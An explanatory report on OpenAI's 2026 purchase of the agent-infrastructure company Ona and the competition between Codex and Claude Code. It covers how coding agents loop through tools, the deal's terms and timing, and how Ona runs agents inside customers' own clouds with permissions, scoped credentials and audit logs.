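# OpenAI's purchase of Ona and the 2026 competition between Codex and Claude Code

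## What are Codex, Claude Code and Ona?

On 11 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would buy Ona, a start-up whose software gives AI agents a place to work in the cloud, and build that software into its own agent, Codex. The next day the French technology site Clubic published *La guerre des agents* ("The war of agents", 2026), whose headline described OpenAI as catching up with Claude, the AI of its rival Anthropic, and suggested that it might be too late.

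Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, AI systems that read a code base (the files that make up a program), edit files, run commands and check the results to complete an assigned task. With an ordinary chatbot, the programmer has to paste a suggested correction into the right file and test it, but a coding agent does both itself.

### How an agent fixes a failing test

Programmers write tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose an online shop has a function that calculates the price of a basket, and a test checks that three €10 items with a 10% discount come to €27. If the function returns €30, the test fails, and the programmer opens the agent and types "fix the failing tests".

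Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* uses the same request as its example and lists six steps the agent might take. The agent runs the tests to see what fails, reads the error message, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. In the shop's case, the error message would show 30 instead of 27, the search would find the function that applies discounts, and the fix might be a single line. If the test still fails, the agent can use the new error message to try again.

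A language model can't do any of this by itself, because it only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how a program on the user's machine acts for the model. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools (one of them runs commands) and a description of the folder the program is working in. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as "run the tests". If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times for one instruction, until the model replies with a message instead of a tool request.

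So the loop stops when the model produces a closing message, whether or not the code is right. A good test suite makes it less likely that the agent will stop with wrong code, since it can check that €30 has become €27. But tests don't guarantee that the code is right, and when OpenAI launched its cloud agent in 2025, it told users that they still had to review all the code by hand before using it.

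The prompt also grows with every step, and a long task can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Codex and Claude Code then replace the conversation history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

### Model, harness and infrastructure

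In the shop example, the model reads the error and proposes the edit. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes results back to it and determines when it stops. Anthropic describes Claude Code as a harness, and Bolin uses the same word for the core that all the Codex products share. The names can be confusing because several OpenAI models have also had "Codex" in their names, and people often say "Claude" when they mean the harness and the model together.

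The agent also needs somewhere to run its commands. Agent infrastructure means the machines, environments, permissions, credentials and logs that an agent needs to work, as distinct from the model. For a programmer working alone, this is mostly a laptop with the right tools installed. A bank must also decide which databases the agent can open, whose password it uses, and who can later find out what it did there. Infrastructure usually includes a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex's terminal tool covers commands run through Codex's own shell, but tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

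Ona supplies infrastructure. Buying it would affect where Codex runs tests, how long it can keep working and what it can access from there. The purchase would not make Codex better at spotting a faulty discount function.

### The two coding agents

Claude Code came out first. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025, the same day as a new Claude model (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described it as a limited research preview of a tool that developers start from the terminal, a text window for typing commands. General release followed on 22 May 2025 (The AI Track, *Anthropic Launches Claude 4 with Full Agent Toolchain and IDE Integrations*). Anthropic's *Claude 4* also announced extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains code editors.

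In April 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal and a close counterpart to Claude Code. On 16 May it added Codex, which *Introducing Codex* (2025) described as a cloud-based agent able to work on many tasks in parallel. Each task ran in its own sandbox on a remote machine, with a copy of the customer's code already loaded, and typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. OpenAI therefore had an agent that ran remotely more than a year before it agreed to buy Ona, which any account of the purchase as an attempt to catch up has to take into consideration.

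ITPro's *OpenAI's Codex developer agent just got a big update* describes a later 2025 update that brought Codex to editors, the code-hosting site GitHub and the ChatGPT iPhone app, and let users move work between their own machine and OpenAI's cloud. By late 2026, Codex and Claude Code had become available in almost the same places. OpenAI's *Codex for Builders* lists a desktop app, the terminal, the web, the phone, the editor and GitHub. Anthropic offers Claude Code in the terminal, in editors, in a desktop app, on the web and on the phone.

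These interfaces differ in where the work happens. An agent in the terminal or the editor normally runs its commands on the user's own computer. A task started on the web runs in the vendor's cloud and continues after the user disconnects. The phone does very little of the work in either case. Anthropic describes its mobile app as a thin client for a session running elsewhere.

For individuals, both agents come with a subscription to the company's chatbot. OpenAI includes Codex in every ChatGPT plan, but the two cheapest, Free and Go, leave out the cloud version. Most ways of running Claude Code require a Claude subscription, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product. Vaughan (2026), in *The New Codex Subscription Landscape*, compared the paid plans in April 2026 and found the same three prices at both companies, $20, $100 and $200 a month, with the more expensive plans allowing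 five and twenty times as much use as the $20 one. Developers could also pay by the amount of text the model processed. The one real difference Vaughan saw for businesses was that OpenAI sold Codex-only seats billed this way and Anthropic had no equivalent.

### From code to office work

An agent that can run commands and edit files can do many things besides programming. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, called Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool. People had used it for tasks such as planning holidays, building slide decks, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven, according to a post by Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny that appears in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*.

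Anthropic answered with Cowork, which it launched on 12 January 2026 for subscribers to its $100 and $200 plans. The user gives Claude access to a folder and describes a result, such as a spreadsheet of expenses made from screenshots, and the agent plans and carries out the steps. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says it is built on the same foundations as Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that the company also used this as a selling point, arguing that software engineers rely on Claude Code for production work and would not if its output needed constant cleaning up. That reasoning applies only partly to office work, because a memo has no test suite and the person who asked for it has to do more of the checking.

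OpenAI's counterpart, ChatGPT Work, followed on 9 July 2026. It gathers information from a user's files and connected apps, produces documents, spreadsheets, slides and simple web apps, and can work on a project for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent with Codex technology built in. On the same day, OpenAI began merging the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, which now includes Chat, Work and Codex. The uses of the coding and office products already overlapped, since by OpenAI's count more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software development.

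### Ona and the closed laptop

Ona, officially Gitpod GmbH and formerly known as Gitpod, became known for cloud development environments, which are workspaces on remote machines with a project's code, tools and settings already installed. It later offered the same kind of workspace to AI agents, along with orchestration, which means starting, scheduling, tracking and coordinating agents and their environments. OpenAI says Ona has helped 2 million developers. Clubic reported this as 2 million customers, but OpenAI did not say how many of the developers had paid.

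Agents need such workspaces because some of their tasks now take so long. A laptop can easily stay open for a ten-minute repair, but moving a large application to a new version of its programming language may take a night or a weekend. If the harness runs on the laptop, closing the lid stops it from carrying out the model's requests and sending back the results, even though the model itself runs in a data centre. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026), Ona's software removes this limit because its sandboxes stay online when developers shut down their workstations.

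Moving the agent to the vendor's cloud also solves that problem, but it can cut the agent off from files on the user's computer. Until July 2026, Anthropic's Cowork depended on the user's computer, and work stopped when the user stepped away, as the company acknowledged in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers and continue with the laptop shut. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, a cloud session can reach a folder on the user's computer only while the desktop app is open there.

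A company has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its code, test databases and internal services sit inside its own network, often with rules about what may leave. The first version of OpenAI's cloud agent could work only with the code and software that the customer had loaded into its sandbox. It had no internet access while it worked, though OpenAI added that as an option within weeks. Ona uses customer-controlled execution, in which the agent runs in the customer's own cloud account while the vendor supplies the model and the coordination. OpenAI could already keep an agent running after the user's laptop closed, but when it announced the deal, it stressed the ability to do so inside the customer's own environment.

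### Users, revenue and limits

Comparisons between Codex and Claude Code lean on three measures, all of them looser than they sound.

Weekly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a given week. When OpenAI announced the Ona deal, it said that more than 5 million people used Codex each week. Someone who asked one question counts the same in such a figure as someone who ran ten agents all week. Each company also decides what counts as use and which products to include in the total. OpenAI's later figures, for example, include ChatGPT Work as well as Codex.

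Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. A product that brings in $200 million in June has a run-rate of $2.4 billion, even if it earned almost nothing the summer before. A fast-growing product's run-rate is therefore much higher than its revenue over the past year, and it is an accurate forecast only if customers keep spending at June's pace.

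A usage limit is a cap on how much agent work a subscriber may run in a given period. In April 2026 both companies measured use over rolling windows of about five hours. *Codex pricing*, an autumn guide from the software vendor Morph, puts the allowance on OpenAI's $20 plan at 15 to 160 messages per window with one of its main models, and says that a weekly cap also applies, for which OpenAI publishes no number. The range is so wide because one message may need two tool calls and the next two hundred. The companies also change the limits often, so the same subscription can buy quite different amounts of work from one month to the next. Anthropic temporarily doubled Cowork's limits, until 5 August, and OpenAI restored the five-hour window on its $20 plan on 25 August.

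### The position at the start of 2026

In January 2026 Codex and Claude Code were less than a year old and already looked similar on paper. Bolin listed OpenAI's range that month as the terminal tool, the cloud agent and an extension for VS Code. Claude Code worked in the terminal and in the same editor. Codex ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, was calling the best model available. The clearest difference in timing was outside programming, where Cowork came out six months before ChatGPT Work. In a mid-February headline, Fortune credited Codex and Claude with a "coding revolution", in which developers said they had given up traditional programming.

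## What did OpenAI buy, and on what terms?

OpenAI bought Ona, a company that Johannes Landgraf and Christian Weichel founded as Gitpod in 2020, according to 陳 (2026) in *OpenAI收購Ona，打造企業AI代理人雲端執行環境*, a report for the Taiwanese technology site iThome. The company sold cloud development environments to human programmers and turned to AI agents only in 2025.

### From Gitpod to Ona

Gitpod started in Kiel, in northern Germany, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI buys Ona to push Codex toward long-running, autonomous coding tasks*. Its first product opened a GitHub project in a browser window, ready to edit and run. Setting up a project by hand can take a day or more, and two colleagues may still end up with slightly different setups. Gitpod creates each environment from a file stored with the code, so everyone gets the same setup.

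In April 2021 the American venture capital firm General Catalyst led a $13 million funding round for Gitpod. Efftinge and Landgraf (2021), in *Next Chapter for Gitpod*, wrote that they had not planned to raise money until Steve Herrod contacted them, having spent the night before their first call configuring Python. In November 2022 Tom Preston-Werner, the founder of GitHub, led another $25 million round. Landgraf (2022), in *The future of writing software happens in Cloud Development Environments (CDEs)*, argued that developers had moved almost everyone else's work to the cloud while still writing software on their own computers.

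Sources disagree on how much Gitpod raised in total. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source developer platform startup Gitpod raises $25M* (2022) put it at $14 million including the new money, which can't be right because the new round alone was $25 million. It also said the company was founded in 2019. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Gitpod Raise?* gives a more plausible $41 million over three rounds, starting with $3 million in 2020, and lists none after 2022. If that record is complete, the company funded its shift to agents with customer revenue and money it had raised before ChatGPT came out.

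The company renamed itself Ona on 2 September 2025 and called the change a re-founding. It argued that agents would define the next era of programming, as the code editor had defined the last (Ona, 2025). The product now had three parts: Environments, the existing workspaces; Agents, the company's own coding agent; and Guardrails, the permissions, policies and logs that large customers wanted.

Some users were sorry to see the old product go. InfoQ (2025) quoted a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News who wrote "RIP to Gitpod, once a great Remote Development Environment" and asked why the agent wasn't a separate product. Another commenter described Ona as an agent layer on top of the existing environments, which is closer to what later interested OpenAI. A workspace that is ready for a new employee to use will also suit an agent. *Ona is joining OpenAI*, Landgraf's letter announcing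 the sale, quotes an unnamed customer who had bought Ona to give thousands of outside developers a cloud environment, then found that agents became the bigger use.

Ona's own agent also made the company a small competitor of Codex and Claude Code. In the renaming post, Ona said that its agent had quickly overtaken Claude Code among its own engineers. It said that in the week before the launch, the agent had co-written 60% of the changes they merged into the main code base and contributed 72% of the lines. The figures cover one week at the company that made the tool, and line counts are a poor measure of useful work. OpenAI did not mention this agent when it announced the purchase. It wanted Ona's technology for running and orchestrating agents, and already had Codex to do the coding.

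### What the company's figures show

OpenAI's figure of 2 million developers matches the number Ona gave nine months earlier for users of its cloud development environments. The 2 million are therefore mostly people who used Gitpod at some point, and the figure doesn't measure how many ever ran an agent there.

Landgraf gave a newer figure, saying that weekly agent sessions had grown 13-fold since the beginning of 2026. The letter's text gives no starting point, so the figure doesn't show whether Ona was running agents on a large scale. Sessions could have risen from 100 a week to 1,300, or from 100,000 to 1.3 million.

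A thirteenfold rise over the roughly 23 weeks before the announcement means that sessions doubled about every six weeks on average. A baseline from the first days of January, when many offices are half empty, would exaggerate the growth somewhat, but a holiday lull is unlikely to explain most of it.

Landgraf did not define a session, so a ten-minute fix and a weekend-long migration may each count as one. Ona had also launched a feature called Automations on 19 November 2025 for recurring agent work, so part of the increase in sessions may have come from jobs that started automatically. We can't estimate revenue from the growth without knowing the number of customers or the price of a session.

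In September 2025, Ona said that its annual recurring revenue from large companies (the yearly value of their subscriptions) had quadrupled in a year, but again gave no starting figure. In the same quarter it signed a contract worth nearly eight figures, or a little under 10 million, but did not specify the currency or the period. This is the closest Ona has come to publishing an absolute number about itself. One contract of this size could account for much of the growth at a young company, so the quadrupling looks less broad.

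The customer list is better evidence of what Ona was worth to a buyer. Landgraf described the customers without naming them: the oldest bank in the United States, one of Europe's largest pharmaceutical companies and one of Asia's largest sovereign wealth funds. Institutions like these are slow to give outside software access to their code and data, because a mistake can expose customers' records or break a rule, but Ona already had their permission. OpenAI said the two companies shared several customers, some of whom were presumably paying for OpenAI's models and Ona's environments separately.

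### From announcement to closing

OpenAI agreed on 11 June 2026 to buy all the shares of Gitpod, Inc., the company operating as Ona, according to MLex's *OpenAI-Ona deal sparks regulatory review in Australia* (2026). It was therefore acquiring the whole business, including its code, staff and customer contracts, rather than licensing the technology or hiring a few engineers. SiliconANGLE called the company Gitpod GmbH, which is a German company's name. An American parent with a German subsidiary would explain both names, and this arrangement is common for European start-ups with American investors.

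Quartz (2026) and other outlets reported that the companies did not disclose the price. The $41 million that investors had put into Ona is a poor guide to it, since that amount reflects what Ona needed between 2020 and 2022, not what a buyer would pay in 2026. OpenAI's other purchases don't narrow the range much, since Quartz put the health-care technology company Torch at around $60 million and the device start-up io at more than $6 billion.

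OpenAI said that the deal needed regulatory approvals before it could close, without listing the regulators, and that the two companies would remain separate and independent until then. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission was among the authorities that took an interest, and on 29 June it asked for views on the deal by 3 July, MLex reported. The commission described Codex as an agent for automating software engineering tasks and Ona as a platform on which companies deploy and orchestrate agents for such tasks. Competition authorities look for this kind of overlap. The review was not a sign of special alarm, since the commission had also been reviewing OpenAI's bid for a British consultancy in May, according to MLex's *OpenAI's bid for Tomoro AI under review by Australian competition watchdog* (2026).

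Australia's competition commission probably cleared the Ona deal or granted it a waiver before it closed on 10 August. This is an inference from the closing date and the country's new merger rules. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, those rules require clearance or a waiver before companies complete a deal that they must report to the commission.

The purchase closed sixty days after it was announced, as Landgraf confirmed in an update to the letter. From then on, the Ona team could work with the Codex team inside OpenAI. ChatGPT Work came out a month before the closing, so it is not evidence of what the purchase achieved.

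### Why Landgraf sold

According to its founder, Ona did not need a buyer. Landgraf wrote that a sale "was not on my mind" three months earlier, that large customers were expanding faster than ever, and that running the company was a joy. Conversations with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Codex head Thibault Sottiaux, and the Codex team led Landgraf to consider selling.

The first of Landgraf's two reasons was what the combination could do for customers. Ona had environments that companies trusted and controlled, while OpenAI had the most advanced models, a more polished product, and research and distribution on a scale Ona could never reach alone. Landgraf wanted to take agents beyond programmers to people who know their business but would never open a terminal, and quoted a customer who already used Ona for diagrams and presentations.

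The second was sympathy with OpenAI's mission. Landgraf wrote that AI should give every person and organisation more agency, "not just a small elite", and praised OpenAI for choosing empowerment and opportunity over fear and obligation. In the letter, Landgraf didn't name anyone who had chosen fear, but Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it talks more about the dangers of AI.

Landgraf's public letter on the day of the sale mentioned neither the price nor the company's weak points, as one would expect. But his first reason is convincing even without the warm language. Ona did not sell a frontier model of its own, though its large customers could choose one through Amazon's or Google's cloud or through a private connection. Several of the companies that made those models also sold coding agents, so Ona depended on competitors for the most important part of its agent. Joining OpenAI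 solved that problem for Ona but created one for customers who preferred another company's model.

### A sale in the week of a stock-market filing

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It confidentially submitted a prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 8 June, three days before the Ona announcement, according to 杨 in *OpenAI收购云环境初创公司Ona，强化AI编程助手Codex竞争力*. Anthropic had made a similar confidential filing a few days earlier, according to 财联社's *瞄准AI代理赛道 OpenAI收购云端平台强化Codex竞争力* (2026).

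A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's accounts and business description before investors see them, and it doesn't commit the company to a listing. So in June both companies had strong reasons to look like the leader in coding agents, while the public could not yet check their accounts.

The timing of the Ona deal is consistent with OpenAI wanting to make its prospectus more attractive, but doesn't establish that motive. If Landgraf's account is right, the idea of a sale took hold sometime after mid-March, and a deal reached after a few months of talks may have been announced near the filing by coincidence. OpenAI had also been buying companies steadily since well before the filing.

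### Other purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic

Several of OpenAI's deals involved agents or the people who build software with them. In October 2025 it bought Software Applications, the maker of Sky, a tool for operating a Mac with AI. In February 2026 it hired Peter Steinberger for his experience with agents for everyday tasks. He had created OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps.

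Two purchases followed in March. Promptfoo made tools that find and fix vulnerabilities in AI applications, and SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI wanted them for Frontier, its platform where companies build their own agents. On 19 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, which makes the popular Python tools uv, Ruff and ty. If the online shop with the faulty discount were written in Python, uv could install the packages it needs, Ruff could flag suspicious code, and ty could catch a function that receives text where it expects a number. An agent can run all three while it works and use their error messages to correct its mistakes. OpenAI said it planned to keep supporting Astral's open-source products after the deal closed.

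OpenAI made other acquisition deals between Promptfoo and Ona, although SiliconANGLE described Promptfoo as its last acquisition before Ona. Bowden (2026), in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Agent Cloud Platform Ona*, mentions that OpenAI bought Hiro Finance in April. Its bid for Tomoro was under review in May. Tomoro helps businesses adapt AI to their own use, mainly with OpenAI's models, so buying it would add staff who can install agents at customers' offices.

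In December 2025, before OpenAI's deals for Astral and Ona, Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, a tool that runs, packages and tests JavaScript programs. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a Bun program, so a fault in Bun could cause a fault in Claude Code. The purchase gave Anthropic control over software that its product already relied on.

Ona, by contrast, brought OpenAI the machines and permissions for running an agent, and customers who had already let agents work inside their own clouds.

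## How does Ona let an agent work for days inside a customer's own cloud?

A service that Ona hosts decides which tasks should run and under what rules. A program in the customer's own cloud account then fetches the code, starts the machines and runs the agent on them. A cloud account is the space a company rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services, or AWS, usually with a private network around it. The task doesn't depend on a laptop, and Landgraf quotes a customer who could start investigating a security breach from a phone during a meeting.

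### From shared servers to a runner

Gitpod arrived at this design over about six years. Bichard (2025), in *Building CISO-approved agent fleet architecture*, a talk by the company's field chief technology officer, went through the versions that didn't work. (A CISO is a chief information security officer, who can often stop a company from adopting a tool like this.)

Gitpod's first version, from 2019, ran all customers' environments on the same shared machines. It took one click to start, but the free computing attracted cryptocurrency miners, and the setup did not meet large companies' security requirements. Gitpod then packaged the system for customers to install themselves. That put the code where customers wanted it, but a company might need two or three people, or a whole team, to keep the installation running. Some customers who tried without Gitpod's help failed. In the third version,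 Gitpod managed the installation inside the customer's AWS account. This worked but was hard to install, and it was expensive because it needed more than one cluster of machines.

The fourth version reduced the permanent part to one small program, the runner. In the 2025 design, the runner cost less than $10 a month and started larger machines only when a person or an agent needed them. OpenAI could have written its own runner, but Gitpod had already spent years learning what banks and drug companies would install and keep using.

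### What passes between Ona and the customer

Ona calls the part it hosts the management plane. According to Ona's *Runner infrastructure*, the management plane handles sign-in, the organisation's settings, its rules for agents, and coordination. The runner does everything that touches the code. It creates the machines, copies the repository (a project's files and their history), inserts passwords, runs the agent, and builds and tests the program.

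When an engineer starts a task in the browser, the management plane checks who the engineer is and has the customer's runner create an environment. The management plane also supplies the organisation's rules, which the runner enforces. The runner reports its own condition to the management plane. According to Ona's *Networking* page, the runner tests its connections to AWS every five minutes and reports the results. Bichard said that Gitpod also kept user identifiers and other records it needed for coordination, while the source code and data stayed with the customer.

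Ona calls this split a security boundary and says that source code, credentials and finished builds never reach the management plane. The claim fits the design for source code, because the runner copies the repository itself, but it looks too strong for credentials. Ona's *How secrets work* says that the company encrypts customers' saved passwords and keys in a database, with a second layer of encryption from Amazon's database service, and that Ona's employees can't decrypt them. Ona would have little reason to mention its employees if the database belonged to the customer, and its list of the services in an AWS runner includes no database. So Ona probably holds these secrets, in a form that its staff can't read. Many banks would accept that, but their security teams should confirm where the secrets are stored before signing a contract.

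### Building, stopping and restoring an environment

Ona's *Background automations* page names two files that describe an environment. `devcontainer.json` specifies the basic software image, the tools and the editor extensions, and `automations.yaml` lists what should start with them, such as a database or a web server. For the online shop with the faulty discount, the first file might specify Python and the shop's packages, and the second might start a small database of test baskets.

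The runner uses these files to set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own processing power, disk and network connection. Each task gets its own machine, so two agents can't overwrite each other's files. Installing everything from scratch can be slow, so Ona can save a snapshot of the finished setup, called a prebuild, and start new environments from it in seconds. On AWS it can also keep a few machines ready, according to Ona's *Development environments*.

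When an environment stops, the files on its disk remain, including edits the agent hasn't yet saved to the project's history. Normally the operating system and the work share a disk, so the work can be lost if the machine fails. Large customers can use two disks instead. Ona's *Dual disk environments* page describes a system disk for the operating system and a data disk for the work. If the machine has to be replaced, Ona attaches the data disk to the new one or recreates the disk from a snapshot. On Google's cloud, a stopped environment can also restart in another zone (a separate group of data centres) when the first has no machines free.

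The data disk preserves files but not running programs. If a machine fails halfway through a three-hour test run, the new machine will have the edited code but must start the tests again.

Time limits on environments also matter for work that lasts days. Administrators can cap how long an environment sits idle before it stops at 30 minutes or at one, three or eight hours, or set no cap, according to Ona's *Environment timeout* page. Ona archives stopped environments after three days by default, and users can restore them until Ona deletes them. Large customers can switch deletion off, according to Ona's *Archive & auto-delete* page. If an agent asks a question on Friday afternoon and the engineer is away until Tuesday, the environment will probably have stopped and been archived by then, but the files should still be there.

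OpenAI's announcement praised Ona's persistent environments, but Ona's *Persistent storage* page recommends long-lived environments for people and a fresh one for every agent task. New environments start quickly enough from a prebuild, and files left over from one task can't interfere with the next. The two positions are compatible if a long project consists of many shorter tasks, with finished work going back to the repository after each. But a single task can also last for days. Ona now runs OpenAI's Codex harness, and Ona's *Codex Agent* page describes a goal mode in which Codex continues until it achieves what the user asked for, which requires one environment to last the whole time.

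### Five controls and the failures they address

When OpenAI announced the purchase, it listed five things companies should control: where agents run, what they can access, which credentials they use, how their activity is recorded and how their work is reviewed. Ona has features for all five, though some are incomplete.

Controlling where the agent runs lets a company follow its own rules about where code may go and give the agent access to systems inside its network. From a runner in the customer's account, the agent can query an internal database or run the full tests against staging, a test copy of the live system, without anyone opening the network to outside connections. A company can also put runners in several regions, for example to keep its European code in Europe.

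An agent inside the customer's cloud might open the wrong system or run a destructive command. Bichard described agents working with the same access as an individual developer, which can be extensive. Ona lets administrators ban particular commands across the organisation. It also has a stricter tool, Veto, which works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to start, so Veto can block forbidden ones there, below the level at which the agent operates.

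Ona's access controls still have two gaps. Its *GitHub* page says Ona asks for broad permissions covering all of a user's repositories, although agents work only with those that someone opens in an environment. Ona plans to add permissions for selected repositories. Its *Guardrails* page lists Datawall, a tool to stop confidential data from leaving an environment, as "coming soon". For now, customers have to block unwanted traffic with their own network rules.

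Scoping a credential means limiting what it opens and for how long. Otherwise a key that an agent accidentally prints in a log might give a stranger access to the company's data for months. Ona's answer uses a standard called OpenID Connect, and Ona's *OpenID Connect (OIDC)* page explains the exchange:

1. The environment asks Ona for a token, a signed statement of which organisation, project and user it belongs to.
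2. The environment presents the token to the customer's cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the details with rules that the customer has written.
3. If they match, the provider issues a temporary credential.

A rule could let environments from the shop's pricing project read the test database and nothing else. The sample token on Ona's page expires after an hour, so a stolen copy would soon be useless, but an agent working for two days would have to keep requesting new ones. By default, the token's main identifier contains only the organisation and project, so a customer who wants different access for different developers has to add a field such as the creator's email address.

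Some services accept only an ordinary password or key. Customers can save these as secrets for the whole organisation, one project or one user, and the runner inserts them when the environment starts. The agent and any code it writes can then read them. OpenAI makes the same assumption in its instructions for customers who run agents in their own sandboxes, and tells them to put in a key that can only connect environments.

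Ona's audit log helps customers trace who or what caused a problem. Each entry records who acted, what they acted on, what they did and when. According to Ona's *Audit logs* page, the log covers the creation, change and deletion of environments, secrets, agents and many other things, and customers can feed the entries into their own security monitoring. Only large customers on the Enterprise plan have the log, and only administrators and people with a special role can read it.

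An investigator can use this kind of audit log to confirm when a particular agent ran in a particular environment, but the log may not include every command the agent typed. To see those, the investigator needs the session logs, which include the agent's messages and the output of its commands. People open session logs through Ona's dashboard, and command output can contain source code, so a cautious customer should ask how the logs reach the browser.

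The last control, review, is meant to stop a bad change from reaching the live system. The agent puts its changes in a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the main code. Programmers already check each other's work this way, so a company doesn't need a new procedure, though it does need enough people to read the proposals.

### An illustration: one library, 50 repositories, two days

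The job below is an illustration. Its steps and limits come from Ona's documentation, but the company, the timings and the mishap are imaginary.

Suppose the online shop has grown into a retailer with 50 repositories for baskets, refunds, delivery and so on. They all calculate prices with the same library, a package of ready-made code. The library's makers have stopped fixing security holes in the old version, so the retailer needs to upgrade. The new version rounds half-cents differently, so every repository needs code edits and tests as well as the new version number.

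On Monday morning, an engineer sets up one of Ona's Automations to take each repository through three steps. First, the agent upgrades the library, repairs whatever breaks and runs the tests. The second step runs the tests again as a fixed command, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report. The third opens a pull request. Ona's training exercise *Lab 5* includes a similar recipe for weekly updates. The engineer tries the Automation on two repositories, as Ona recommends, and starts the full run at 10:00. The run uses a service account, an identity for automatic work, which keeps the agents' activity separate from the engineer's in the logs.

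Large customers can have agents working on 25 repositories at once and up to 100 in a run, according to Ona's *Plans and limits*. The engineer chooses five at once because all the agents test against the same staging database and could overload it. If each of the 50 repositories takes four and a half hours, the run will last about 45 hours and finish at 07:00 on Wednesday. With 25 at once, it would take nine hours. Each repository is a separate job, so no machine has to run for the full 45 hours.

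At 18:00 the engineer closes the laptop. Five repositories are finished, five are in progress and 40 are waiting. The copied code, the unfinished edits and the harness are on machines in the retailer's AWS account, not on the laptop. The engineer can check progress from a phone that evening.

The secrets aren't on the laptop either. The runner holds the GitHub login. The password for the retailer's private package store is a project secret. Ona probably stores it in encrypted form, and the runner copies it into each environment at the start. For the staging database, each environment exchanges a token for a temporary credential. At one hour per credential, an environment would need five to finish a repository.

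At 03:00 on Tuesday, the machine working on refunds fails. The other four agents continue because each has its own machine. In the morning the engineer finds the refunds job marked "Failed", opens its session log and reruns the Automation for that repository alone. The retailer has lost at most four and a half hours of one agent's work. A separate data disk might have saved the unfinished edits, but starting over is simpler for a job this short. The disk would matter much more if an agent had spent two days on one very large repository.

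By Wednesday the reviewers have 50 pull requests, each with the changed lines, a summary and the test results. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person more than eight hours. The reviewers can't safely skip this work, because the tests can miss errors. If the delivery repository's tests use only whole euros, for example, they will all pass even though the new rounding has changed what some customers pay.

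### Laptop, vendor's cloud or customer's cloud

The retailer could have run the same agents on a laptop or in a vendor's cloud, such as OpenAI's or Ona's. Ona Cloud runs environments in Frankfurt and Northern Virginia for customers who don't want to manage a runner.

| | Laptop | Vendor's cloud | Customer's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Work stops when the laptop sleeps | Work continues after the user disconnects | Work continues after the user disconnects |
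| Data exposure | The model provider receives whatever the agent puts in its prompts | The vendor also hosts a copy of the code | The code stays in the customer's account, apart from what goes into prompts |
| Set-up effort | Install the agent and the project's tools | Very little, unless the agent needs internal systems | 30 to 60 minutes for the runner, plus approvals |
| Who pays for computing | The laptop's owner | The vendor, which charges through a plan or by use | The customer, through its bill from AWS or Google |

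The vendor's cloud provides persistence as well as the customer's does and is much easier to start with. The reasons to choose the customer's cloud are in the other rows of the table. Ona's *AWS runners* page recommends the customer's cloud for teams that must keep their code and its execution in their own network or want tighter control of that network. It recommends Ona Cloud to everyone else for a faster start.

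The set-up estimate of 30 to 60 minutes leaves out the slowest part, which is getting the network details. Bichard said that installation could take as little as three minutes once those were ready, but that customers usually had to find out who owned the relevant part of the network and who could allocate it. In a large bank, this may take far longer than the installation.

The runner is cheap, but the customer also pays for every machine the agents use. A company that allows no traffic over the public internet needs 16 private connections to Amazon's services as well. Ona puts each connection at about $7.20 a month per zone, so a single zone costs roughly $115 a month before data charges. Model use is billed separately, and large customers who run Codex this way pay for it through their own account with a model provider. On Ona Cloud, Ona charges for the environment and lets users cover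 Codex's model requests with their ChatGPT plan.

A vendor's cloud can be stricter than the customer's about secrets. In the version that OpenAI documented in March 2026, Codex's cloud service made secrets available while it set up the environment and removed them before the agent started, so the agent couldn't leak a password or use one to log in to a staging database. The retailer's upgrade needed that database, and many tasks at large companies will need similar access.

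### What customer control leaves open

If the agent uses a model hosted outside the customer's network, the text it sends to that model leaves the network, although Ona says that with a runner in the customer's network, "everything stays in your network". To repair the refunds code, the harness has to put parts of that code into a prompt, along with error messages and perhaps a few rows from a test database. If the model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI receives all of this.

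Customers have some choice over which company receives the agent's prompts. In mid-2026, Ona's *Model access* page said that Ona supplied the models by default and let large customers use their own provider only by exception. Later instructions for Codex require customers with their own runner to set up a connection to OpenAI's models, which can go through Amazon's Bedrock service. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon may prefer Bedrock because it doesn't have to trust another company with its code, though its prompts still leave the machines it controls.

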